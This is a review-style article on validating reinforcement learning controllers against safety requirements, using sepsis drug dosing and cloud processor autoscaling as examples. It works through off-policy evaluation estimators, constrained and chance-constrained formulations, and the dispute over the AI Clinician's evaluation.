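# Validating reinforcement learning controllers against safety requirements in medicine and computing

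## What is validated and what counts as a safety requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. The software learns a policy, a rule that maps the observed situation to an action. Researchers have built such policies to choose drug doses in intensive care and to divide processors, memory and network bandwidth among computer programs. The harm from a poor decision may appear only hours later in medicine or seconds later in computing, so hospitals and operators of computing services need evidence about a policy before they rely on it. People loosely call gathering that evidence validation, although engineers also give the word a narrower meaning.

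### A dosing policy and a processor policy

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids no longer maintain blood pressure, so clinicians add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that hospital mortality in septic shock is over 40% and that the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still debated. Sepsis has become the usual medical test case for reinforcement learning because this question is open and large archives of intensive-care records are available.

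Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the problem in its standard form. The state summarizes what the hospital knows about the patient. They drew it from 47 features, including vital signs and laboratory results, recorded for 19,275 patients and aggregated over 4-hour periods. The action is one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward is a number that scores the result of each step. Here it is zero until the last step, then positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one patient's stay, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for every step. A policy's expected return is its average return over all the patients it might treat.

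With a suitable reward, that average is easy to interpret. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulated sepsis ward with 716 patient states, a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no discounting, so that expected return equals the probability of survival. Random treatment scores 0.78 and the best possible policy 0.88. The simulation admits only actions that clinicians took at least 20 times in a given state, and replaces any rarer action with a random choice among the admitted ones. "Random" treatment therefore stays close to what clinicians did, which helps explain the small gap, and the 0.78 does not measure the effect of doses they rarely or never gave. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulation to guide medical practice.

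Survival is a sparse reward signal, so many researchers add proxies that can be measured earlier. The sepsis reward in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) combines an organ failure score and the blood lactate level with a final 15 points for survival or minus 15 for death. These proxies speed up learning, but they also let a policy collect reward by improving a laboratory value without helping the patient.

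The second example is an autoscaler, a program that adds or removes processors for a web service as traffic changes. Conventional autoscalers react when usage crosses a fixed threshold. *VERA* (2026) argues that the task suits reinforcement learning because each allocation influences later states of the system. In *Reclaimer*, Fettes, Karanth and colleagues (2023) show how strong that influence can be. In one experiment, they cut each component of a hotel-booking service to half a processor core under heavy load. Within three seconds, queues had filled and responses were too slow. After ten seconds they restored the maximum allocation, and the queues took another 15 seconds to empty.

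Their learned controller, also named Reclaimer, reads the state every second (traffic, memory use, processor use and response times) and sets each component's share of the cores (the action). The reward is −1 whenever tail latency, the response time of the slowest 1% of requests, exceeds its limit. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of cores left unallocated times α, a weight the designer picks.

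### Who acts, and where the learning takes place

The two examples differ in who carries out the action. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, is clinical decision support, which means it recommends a dose and a clinician decides whether to give it. Reclaimer is closed-loop control, since its allocations go straight to the operating system. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the patient's treatment results from a joint human–AI policy. Testing the recommendations alone does not measure that joint policy. In closed-loop control, the policy being tested is the one that acts, but its errors take effect immediately. Closed-loop control is not limited to computing, as researchers have also tried it for anaesthesia. Zhao argues that more immediate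 and irreversible actions should require more evidence.

Policies also differ in whether they learn online, by trial and error on the live system, or offline, from a fixed set of records made under some earlier behaviour policy, such as clinicians' past decisions. In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues tested online learning on a five-node cluster, using recorded workloads from Microsoft's cloud. Over its first 100 training episodes, a learning autoscaler broke its service-level objective (a target such as 99% of requests answered within 100 milliseconds) 56.1 times as often as a rule-based one, with about 280 violations compared with five. Between episodes 301 and 400, it still broke the objective 10 times as often.

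No hospital could accept such a learning curve, so medical work is nearly always offline. Offline learning has its own characteristic failure, which is to overrate options that rarely appear in the data. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the data held almost no untreated cases to show that withholding treatment is worse, the learning algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment.

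### Specification and need

Engineers distinguish between verifying and validating a finished policy. Verification uses objective evidence to establish whether the policy meets its specification. Validation, in the narrow sense, establishes whether the policy does what its users need in the place where they use it. A policy can pass verification and fail validation if its specification is wrong. For example, critical-care teams have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and a developer could verify that a policy's recommendations serve that target. But *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports growing evidence that a single target does not suit all patients with sepsis, so the verified policy could still fail validation.

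A safety requirement is a specification derived from a hazard, which is a situation that can lead to harm. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) gives the example of a delivery vehicle. A structured review of what could go wrong found that spending about 20 time steps in total inside an unsafe zone put the cargo at substantial risk. The engineers used this finding and the vehicle's mission to write numerical requirements, such as a probability of at least 0.6 that the vehicle reaches its destination with energy left. The method verifies against these requirements but assumes they are correct, and their justification belongs in the wider safety case.

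For sepsis, the same derivation might start from the hazard of untreated low blood pressure and end with the requirement that the policy must recommend treatment in more than 99.9% of periods of low blood pressure. For the web service, the hazard is a stalled response, and the requirement is an upper limit on tail latency.

### Why a high average return is not enough

Neither of those requirements is about return, which adds together everything the designer chose to score, so a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. With Reclaimer's reward, it is easy to compute how many latency violations a saving in cores can offset. Suppose one policy allocates 60% of the cores and never breaks the latency limit. With α at 1, it averages a reward of 0.4 a second. A second policy allocates 30% of the cores and receives 0.7 in each second that it meets the limit. It has the higher return as long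 as it breaks the limit in fewer than about 18% of all seconds. That threshold rises to 37% with α at 10 and falls to about 3% with α at 0.1. Fettes and colleagues tried these three weights and chose 1, with which their controller met the limit throughout its tests. That is a good result for the policy they trained, but the reward did not guarantee it.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker case from power-grid planning, with violations recorded separately from reward. An exact solver found that the best plan satisfying every constraint scores −267.7. One learned policy scored −19 but had a violation cost of 689,140. Two others scored −298 and −313 with no violations. Ranking the policies by return alone would put the dangerous one first. In this deterministic task, a score above the constrained optimum was a sign that the policy had broken the rules, but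 a hospital has no exact solver to calculate that optimum.

Averages also don't show which patients are harmed. Two sepsis policies with the same survival rate may differ in which patients die, perhaps because one neglects a small group that the other treats well.

### Limits on average cost and limits on probability

The usual remedy is to keep harm in a separate account. Alongside the reward r, the designer defines a cost c for each step, for example 1 whenever the policy breaks a requirement, and looks for the policy that solves

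maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes, t counts the steps and d is the permitted budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rank it among the most popular of the seven formulations they compare, largely because cost accumulates just as reward does and existing algorithms carry over with little change.

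The limit d, however, applies to the average across patients. Suppose each violation counts as 1, there is no discounting, and d is 0.1. A policy that commits one violation each in 10% of patients and none in the rest meets the limit exactly. So does a policy that commits ten violations each in 1% of patients and none in the rest. With 4-hour steps, the second policy could leave one patient in a hundred with 40 hours of untreated low blood pressure.

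An alternative is to limit the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ

With δ at 0.05, this constraint rejects the policy that harms 10% of patients once but allows the one that harms 1% of them ten times. It counts the patients harmed and ignores how badly each one fares. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a version that accounts for severity by requiring each episode's total cost to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. A threshold of three violations and a δ of 0.005 would rule out the second policy. This version is harder to compute because the set of acceptable policies loses the structure that makes the average-cost problem solvable by linear programming.

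The average-cost limit gives some control over the probability of a violation because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the chance of any unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.1 therefore ensures that at most 10% of patients suffer a violation. A probability limit does not control average cost in the same way. The policy with ten violations in 1% of patients meets a probability limit of 0.05, but its average cost is 0.1. Discounting weakens the guarantee that the average-cost limit provides. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the probability can exceed the budget by more when episodes are longer or γ is further below 1. With γ at 0.95, a violation 13 steps into a stay, about the average length in the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, counts for only 0.51, so a budget of 0.1 lets nearly 20% of patients suffer one.

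In this literature, "with high probability" can refer to the learning process rather than to individual episodes. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, and it limits the average cost, not the cost of any single episode.

Policies can also exploit probability limits, because once an episode contains a violation, further violations in it don't count against the limit. In the simplest environment of *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), safe episodes under the standard formulation had an average cost of 16.38, while those with a violation averaged only 0.96. The controller was using up its permitted share of failures to lower its overall cost. When the problem rewarded good performance only in safe episodes, the average cost of unsafe ones rose to 6.85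 and the incentive to fail disappeared. A dosing policy under the same kind of limit could concentrate its permitted failures on the patients who are hardest to treat.

Some requirements allow no violations. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not appear only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards, and suggests guardrails on individual actions. In computing, shields and fallback policies serve a similar purpose by overriding the learned controller.

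### The evidence ladder

A safety requirement specifies what to look for but not how much evidence is enough. For healthcare, Zhao proposes a six-level ladder of evidence, in which the higher levels depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a narrative review, and has no regulatory force. Most of it also applies to computing, as the last column shows.

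| Rung | Question | Typical evidence in healthcare | Counterpart in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem faithful to the clinic? | Stakeholder review; reasons for the choice of state, action and reward | Choice of latency target and reward weights |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding and missing data | Partial: coverage of logged allocations |
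| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates with uncertainty; simple baselines | Direct measurement on a test system |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible change? | Subgroups, shifted conditions, worst cases | Changed workloads and traffic surges |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real workflow? | Silent trials, randomisation, controlled rollout | Staged rollout on live traffic |
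| Lifecycle | Does the value last after deployment? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeat audits | Monitoring and retraining |

Validation at the formulation rung requires much the same in medicine and computing. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes an autoscaler whose reward gives latency a weight of 0.55 and divides the rest among processor efficiency, completed requests and stability. Varying the latency weight moved the mean reward by 0.449, more than varying any other weight did. Zhao would also want to know whether the policy changed, because if small changes in the weights flip the policy, the specification is probably unsettled.

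Qiu and colleagues stress-tested a trained autoscaler by changing file sizes, computations and traffic levels, which reduced its reward by 12.8% to 21.8%. Moving it to a different application reduced its reward by 45.6%. For lifecycle validation, they use a monitor that restarts training when recent rewards drop too low or vary too much. The monitor protects performance better than safety because the reward combines latency with utilisation, so higher processor utilisation can hide a rise in violations unless the operator counts violations separately.

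The two settings differ in identification and estimation. A rule-based autoscaler acts on measurements that the operator can log, so an engineer can work out from the log why it acted. Clinicians respond to things that never enter the record. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, and this confounding can make a helpful drug look harmful. The engineer can also run a candidate policy on a test cluster and measure its return directly. For a dosing policy, the first estimate has to come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whom clinicians treated by their own judgement. Zhao finds that most of the medical literature has not gone beyond off-policy evaluation.

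## Estimating a treatment policy's value from past patient records

Medical studies commonly use four off-policy estimators to predict the return of a new target policy from records made under clinicians' behaviour policy. Importance sampling and weighted importance sampling weight patients by how well their recorded treatment matches the target policy. Fitted Q-evaluation predicts outcomes with a model. The doubly robust estimator starts from such a model and uses the weights to correct its predictions.

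### Reweighting the patients who match

The probability of a patient's record depends partly on the illness and partly on the policy. The illness determines how likely each state is to follow from the previous state and dose. The policy determines how likely each recorded dose was in the state where the patient received it. Switching from the behaviour policy b to the target policy π changes only the policy's part. When an analyst divides the record's probability under π by its probability under b, the illness terms cancel and leave the importance weight

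w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(a|s) and b(a|s) are the probabilities of choosing action a in state s, and Π multiplies the ratios for all steps t. A record that would be four times as common under the target policy gets a weight of 4, which makes up for its rarity in the data. Importance sampling multiplies each patient's return G by the weight and averages over all N patients:

IS = (1/N) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ

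Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if someone collected the data many times. It needs no model of how the disease progresses.

In a small example, patients A, B, C and D each had two treatment decisions. Survival scores +100, death scores −100, and there is no discounting. The target policy picks a single dose in each state. Patient A received that dose both times and survived. Clinicians choose it for half of such patients at each step, so A's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. Patient B also received the target dose both times, but died. Clinicians choose it for 50% and 80% of such patients at B's two steps, so B's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. C and D each received a different dose at least once. The target policy could not have produced their records, so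 their weights are 0 regardless of outcome.

IS = (4 × 100 + 2.5 × (−100) + 0 + 0) / 4 = 37.5

If B had survived as well, the estimate would have been 162.5, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The reason is that the weights average 1 over many samples but happen to average 1.625 in this one. Weighted importance sampling fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

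WIS = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ = 150 / 6.5 = 23.1

The estimate always falls within the range of the returns in the data, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient matches, for example, the estimate equals that patient's return whatever the weight. The bias shrinks as more patients match.

Both estimators require coverage, meaning that clinicians must at least sometimes have chosen each action the target policy would choose, in the same state. The analyst must also know the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each action, and in practice has to estimate them from the same records. Small errors in these estimates compound over successive steps. If clinicians give a certain dose half the time but the fitted probability is 45%, the weight for one step is 11% too high, and the combined weight over 18 such steps is about 6.7 times its correct value.

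Finally, the state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this, and even well-recorded data can lose information when an analyst compresses them. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a sepsis policy. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. When the policy depends this much on an arbitrary clustering, an analyst has little reason to trust any one set of states or the weights that depend on them.

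### How matching patients vanish

The effective sample size expresses how much information remains after weighting:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if they all have the same weight, and falls towards 1 if one patient's weight is much larger than the rest. In the example it is 6.5² / (4² + 2.5²) = 42.25 / 22.25 = 1.9, so the estimate carries about as much information as two equally weighted patients. Some studies use the term for the number of patients with non-zero weight, which is 2 here. The formula never gives a value above that count.

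The share of patient records that match the target policy at every step falls quickly as stays get longer. If clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, a 72-hour record with 18 four-hour steps has a 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, chance of matching throughout. The best-known sepsis policy was based on 17,083 patients, of whom about 28 would remain.

Real decisions are not independent, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same problem when they learned sepsis policies from 80% of their records and tested them on the other 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients kept a non-zero weight. When they tested the deterministic policy closest to clinical practice, which always gives the treatment clinicians most often choose in a given state, only 167 patients had treatment that matched the policy.

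The patients who remain also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps in the same test, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. At 70% agreement per step, a four-step stay has a 24% chance of matching the policy throughout, nearly 150 times the chance for an 18-step stay. Giving long stays larger weights corrects for this in theory, but there may be no long stays left to weight.

One remedy is to weight each reward using only the steps that led up to it, so that later mismatches don't erase earlier rewards. This per-decision version helps with a condition such as diabetes, where each glucose reading can produce a reward. It doesn't help plain importance sampling in sepsis when the only reward is survival at the end. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that spread their recommendation over several doses, since more patient records then keep a nonzero weight. A clinician would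 choose among those doses, which may be desirable anyway.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole records to match. Its central quantity is Q(s,a), the expected return for a patient in state s who receives action a now and the target policy's choices from then on. This value has to be consistent from one step to the next:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

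The analyst starts with Q at zero everywhere. For each recorded step, the analyst computes r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and π(s′) the target policy's choice there. The analyst then fits a regression that predicts these numbers from the state and the action, replaces the old Q with it, and repeats the process until the values settle. After the first pass, Q predicts only the immediate reward, and each further pass adds the reward from one more future step. The final estimate is the average of Q over patients' first states, with the target policy's first dose as the action.

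Suppose the analyst now fits Q to a separate set of records in which every patient reaches the same second state. Ten patients received the target dose there and six survived, so Q is (600 − 400)/10 = 20. With no earlier reward and no discounting, the value at the first step is also 20. Some of these patients may have received a different first dose, but fitted Q-evaluation still uses their records, which importance sampling would have discarded.

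The regression also estimates values for state–action pairs that the records don't contain, and the data can't correct errors in these estimates. Riachi and colleagues describe earlier work in which such estimates were too high even when the training data came from an optimal policy. Because each pass trains on the previous pass's predictions, an error in a late state spreads back to earlier ones. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem with a related method that estimates value from a fitted model of how patients move between states. With their rewards and discounting, clinicians' decisions scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 over a stay of average length. The model valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require that no patients die and that they leave intensive care much sooner.

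A model can also fail because its predictions barely depend on treatment. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained neural networks on records of 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of sepsis 6 to 18 hours ahead. The predictions were about as accurate with doses set to zero or shuffled among patients as with the real doses. Clinicians' doses may vary too little to leave a measurable effect, although Park and colleagues allow that their models may have failed to use the dose information. An outcome model with the same weakness would give nearly every policy the same value.

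### Correcting the model with weights

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction for the model's errors. Working backwards from the last step, the analyst computes

V(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

where hats mark the model's predictions, V̂ is the predicted value of following the target policy, and ρₜ is the weight for that single step. The bracket holds the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

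With the model's value of 20, patient A's estimate is 20 + 2 × (100 − 20) = 180 at the second step and 20 + 2 × (180 − 20) = 340 at the first. For patient B, the same calculation gives −130 and then −280. Patients C and D stay at 20 because the correction is multiplied by zero at the step where their treatment differs from the target policy. The average of 340, −280, 20 and 20 is 25.

The doubly robust estimator is so named because only its weights or its model needs to be correct. If the weights are correct, the corrections cancel the model's errors on average. If the model is correct, the corrections average zero even with poor weights. Neither guarantee holds when both are wrong. Since the corrections rely on the weights, the estimator is also less reliable when few patients received treatments that match the policy.

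Gottesman and colleagues compared these approaches on sepsis records, repeating the analysis over 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimators, including doubly robust, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. Dividing by the sum of the weights made the estimates plausible, but the same few patients still determined them. The weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than clinicians' decisions, though Gottesman and colleagues warn that it retains some of its model's upward bias. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy no longer had an advantage, and never treating anyone had the highest estimated value.

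### The AI Clinician's original evaluation

The dispute over the 2018 AI Clinician shows how much can depend on these choices. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one Boston hospital. It divided patients' conditions into 750 states. As in the standard formulation, the policy chose among 25 treatments every four hours for up to 72 hours. Survival at 90 days earned a reward of +100, and death earned −100.

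"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" built 500 models from different clusterings of 80% of its development data. It used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% to estimate each policy's value, and selected the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. In a test on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the estimated median value was 56.9 for clinicians' decisions and 84.5 for the AI policy. The AI policy recommended less fluid on average than clinicians gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians. The paper concluded that the AI policy's treatments were on average reliably more valuable than those clinicians chose.

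That gain is very large. Ignoring discounting, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 22% and 84.5 to about 8%. According to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed to reduce deaths from sepsis. Picking the best of 500 candidates also favours policies whose estimates are high by luck. Testing on records from other hospitals guards against this, but it does not remove a bias that both sets of records share, such as clinicians' tendency to treat sicker patients more aggressively.

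The paper's other evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had made a similar argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, though they found the pattern weaker in the sickest patients and advised against relying on their policy for those patients. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy of random doses and for one that never treats, and got the same U-shaped curve both times. Most of the doses these policies can recommend are tiny compared with the largest ones clinicians give, so the gap between the actual and recommended dose mostly reflects the actual dose. The plot therefore shows that heavily treated patients, who are usually sicker, die more often, whichever policy the analyst is testing.

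### Why withholding treatment can score well

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues reported that a "zero-drug" policy, which gives neither fluids nor vasopressors, usually scored higher than clinicians. A hypothetical hospital has 800 mildly ill patients and 200 severely ill ones, each needing one decision. Clinicians treat half of the mildly ill patients and all of the severely ill ones. Of the mildly ill, 5% die with or without treatment. Of the severely ill, 40% die with treatment and 90% would die without it. Under the clinicians' decisions, 12% of all patients die, and 22% would die if nobody received treatment.

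Weighted importance sampling gives the opposite result. The only patients who match the zero-drug policy are the 400 untreated mild cases, each with a weight of 2, so the estimated mortality is 5%. The estimate is also 5% for a policy that copies clinicians for mild cases and withholds treatment only from severe ones, because all 800 mild cases get a weight of 1 and all 200 severe cases get a weight of 0. By this estimate, the second policy would cut deaths by more than half, but it would actually nearly double them.

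In both cases, the weights add up to 800 instead of 1,000 because a fifth of the patients have no counterpart in the matching records. This shortfall could alert a reader to the gap, but weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, so the shortfall doesn't show in the result. With real data, clinicians might leave one or two severe cases untreated. Those patients would have very large weights, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether they lived.

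The same mistake can occur during learning, because there are also few untreated severe cases to learn from. Park and colleagues summarise a related explanation from Jeter and colleagues, who note that common treatments for severe illness have consistently low recorded returns, while rare treatments have noisy returns, some of which are high by chance. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to pick a rare one whose value is inflated by noise. If the evaluation then drops the patients who could expose this error, it gives the policy a good score.

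Confounding can also make treatment look more beneficial than it is. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues trained a policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide with the physician to stop extraordinary measures, and that the training data did not record these decisions. Some patients therefore went untreated because they were expected to die, which would make withholding vasopressors look more dangerous than it was.

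### The reply to the critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients and cannot be compared with the others. They argued that their own policy did not share this flaw, because a policy strongly biased towards untreated patients would recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Their explanation of the zero-drug score is correct, but it implies that their estimator can rank a dangerous policy above clinicians. The dosing pattern is weak evidence that the AI policy's own score was sound, because they derived each of the 500 candidate policies from a model of how patients move between states and used weighted importance sampling only to choose among them. A policy could therefore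 recommend plenty of vasopressor and still owe its score to a few unusual patients whose treatment matched it.

They also reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where they took it 5% of the time or less. This rules out the most extreme extrapolation in the 513 states, but a 5% threshold still allows large weights. An action with a probability of 5% has a weight of 20 for a single step, and two such actions in a row have a weight of 400.

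In a check on the model, 2.5 million simulated patient stays under the clinicians' policy gave a predicted mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The match shows that the model reproduces the care it was fitted to, but it is little evidence of what would happen under doses that clinicians seldom gave.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased, and that four-hour steps are coarse. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device. Researchers later tested it against specific clinical hazards, which provides a different kind of evidence from an estimate of average return.

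### When the estimators agree

Because a single estimator can mislead, evaluators can run several and check whether they agree. In the worked example, weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator gave similar values of 23.1, 20 and 25. This agreement is less reassuring when one considers what would have happened if patient A had died.

| Estimator | Patient A survives | Patient A dies |
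|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 37.5 | −162.5 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 23.1 | −100 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 20 | 20 |
| Doubly robust | 25 | −175 |

The close agreement depended on the outcome of one patient. Fitted Q-evaluation stays at 20 only because its model came from other records.

*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), relies on agreement of this kind. They trained a policy to recommend doses of two anaesthetics, propofol and ketamine, using records of 614 episodes in burn patients aged 65 or over. They evaluated it with all four estimators, on a scale where a model that imitates clinicians scores 1. The policy scored 1.289 with importance sampling, 1.274 with the weighted version, 1.261 with the doubly robust estimator and 1.243 with fitted Q-evaluation. Yuan and colleagues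 take the narrow range of 0.046 as a sign that the result is stable even if assumptions about the shift between policies are wrong.

Such close agreement is surprising. Plain importance sampling gave Gottesman and colleagues impossible values with only 25 possible treatments. The anaesthesia policy chooses from a continuous range of doses, which should make it harder to find matches with what clinicians gave. The estimators would agree if the policy hardly departed from clinicians' practice, because the weights would all be near 1, but such a policy would be unlikely to improve returns by a quarter. The table of results does not include an effective sample size, which would help to settle the matter. According to the paper's text, a version without safety constraints had a higher importance-sampling score than the proposed policy, but the table gives it a lower one (1.214 against 1.289).

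Agreement between the estimators could not rule out a bias that affects all of them, even with thousands of matching patients. In these records, patients who received ketamine as well as propofol had less inflammation beforehand, and 6.9% of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1% of those who received propofol alone. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference in inflammation to clinicians' choice of patients and adjust for it in their comparisons, but they can adjust only for what the database holds. If anaesthetists also favoured ketamine for patients who looked healthier in ways that nobody recorded, all four estimators would overstate the drug's benefit, and they might agree closely on the wrong answer. Zhao therefore warns that agreement is a diagnostic and that researchers still need to examine the assumptions the estimators share.

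Agreement between estimators that use the same weights is especially weak evidence that they are right. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) evaluated a policy that follows clinicians for the least and most severely ill patients and a learned policy for those in between. The clinicians' average return in the records was 9.90. Weighted importance sampling valued the blended policy at 12.1 and a weighted doubly robust estimator at 12.8, and the researchers suggested that this shared trend might indicate a real improvement. A fitted Q model, which used no weights, valued all five policies in the comparison between 9.33 and 9.36, with the clinicians' policy marginally the best. But its estimate for the clinicians' policy was about half a point below their recorded average, so it could hardly be relied on to rank policies that differed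 by a few hundredths.

Disagreement between estimates is often more informative than agreement because it points to problems an analyst can check. When a model-based estimate favours a policy and a weighted one does not, the model may be extrapolating, or too few patients may have received treatment that matches the policy. Zhao argues that researchers should report such disagreement as a result, rather than report only the estimate that favours their policy. Confounding can bias both estimates, but a randomised trial avoids it. For a rule on vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure, researchers can now compare estimates from records with a later trial.

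### Reporting the evidence and abstaining where it is thin

For each policy, Zhao recommends reporting at least two families of estimator where feasible, with confidence intervals and the effective sample size. Researchers should also report how far the policy departs from clinicians' behaviour and what fraction of its decisions fall outside reliable support in the data. They should compute all of this on records not used for tuning. The effective sample can be small even in a large database, since millions of records may include almost no examples of a rare treatment in a rare condition.

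Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) followed much of this advice in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove excess fluid, and the policy decides once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give one to a patient who needs oxygen. Because there are only two actions and few steps, matches are much easier to find than in sepsis. They trained the policy on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

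They also limited how far the policy could stray from what clinicians do. In 36 of its 60 states, the choice made little difference to the predicted outcome, so the policy defers to the clinician. The target and behaviour policies are the same in those states, so the step has a weight of 1 and no patient drops out. In 22 other states the policy recommends what most clinicians already do, and in the remaining two it goes against the majority. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the test set. When the researchers removed the option to defer, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data.

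The estimated benefit was modest. Across the test set, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. That is far better support than 25 patients out of 3,855, but partly because the policy departs so little from current practice, and a policy identical to the clinicians' would keep every patient while offering no improvement.

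A good effective sample size does not remove confounding either. In the two disputed states, the policy always recommends a diuretic, while clinicians gave one about a third of the time. Lee and colleagues note that these patients had mild kidney impairment, which might explain the clinicians' caution. If clinicians relied on signs missing from the record to treat only patients whose kidneys seemed able to cope, the patients whose treatment matched the policy would have done better with or without the drug. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may remain and regard the result as a reason for a prospective study.

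The safest output is no recommendation when hardly any comparable patients received the treatment a policy would recommend. Li, Li and Li (2026) reviewed policies for adjusting pumps that support a failing heart in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*. They advise that a policy should abstain when it would otherwise recommend an action never seen in similar patients. They add that this rule comes from general methodology and that nobody has yet tested it for heart pumps. Zhao would extend the principle by using uncertainty to determine whether a system recommends, defers, asks for more information or passes the case to a person.

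A system that abstains whenever its evidence is weak would abstain most often for the sickest patients, because data tend to be thinnest for them. Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced the number of possible sepsis treatments from 25 to nine to improve coverage, and gave clinicians a setting that moves the recommendation closer to usual practice. Their model's estimates still became less certain as patients deteriorated, partly because such states were uncommon in its training data.

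## A vasopressin rule from patient records and a later randomised trial

Clinicians usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and add vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low. International guidelines suggest this order but set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin, and practice varies widely. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on hospital records to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, associated the rule with fewer deaths and seemed to support giving vasopressin earlier. In October 2026, a randomised trial called VASSPR reported that a lower threshold for starting the drug did not improve survival.

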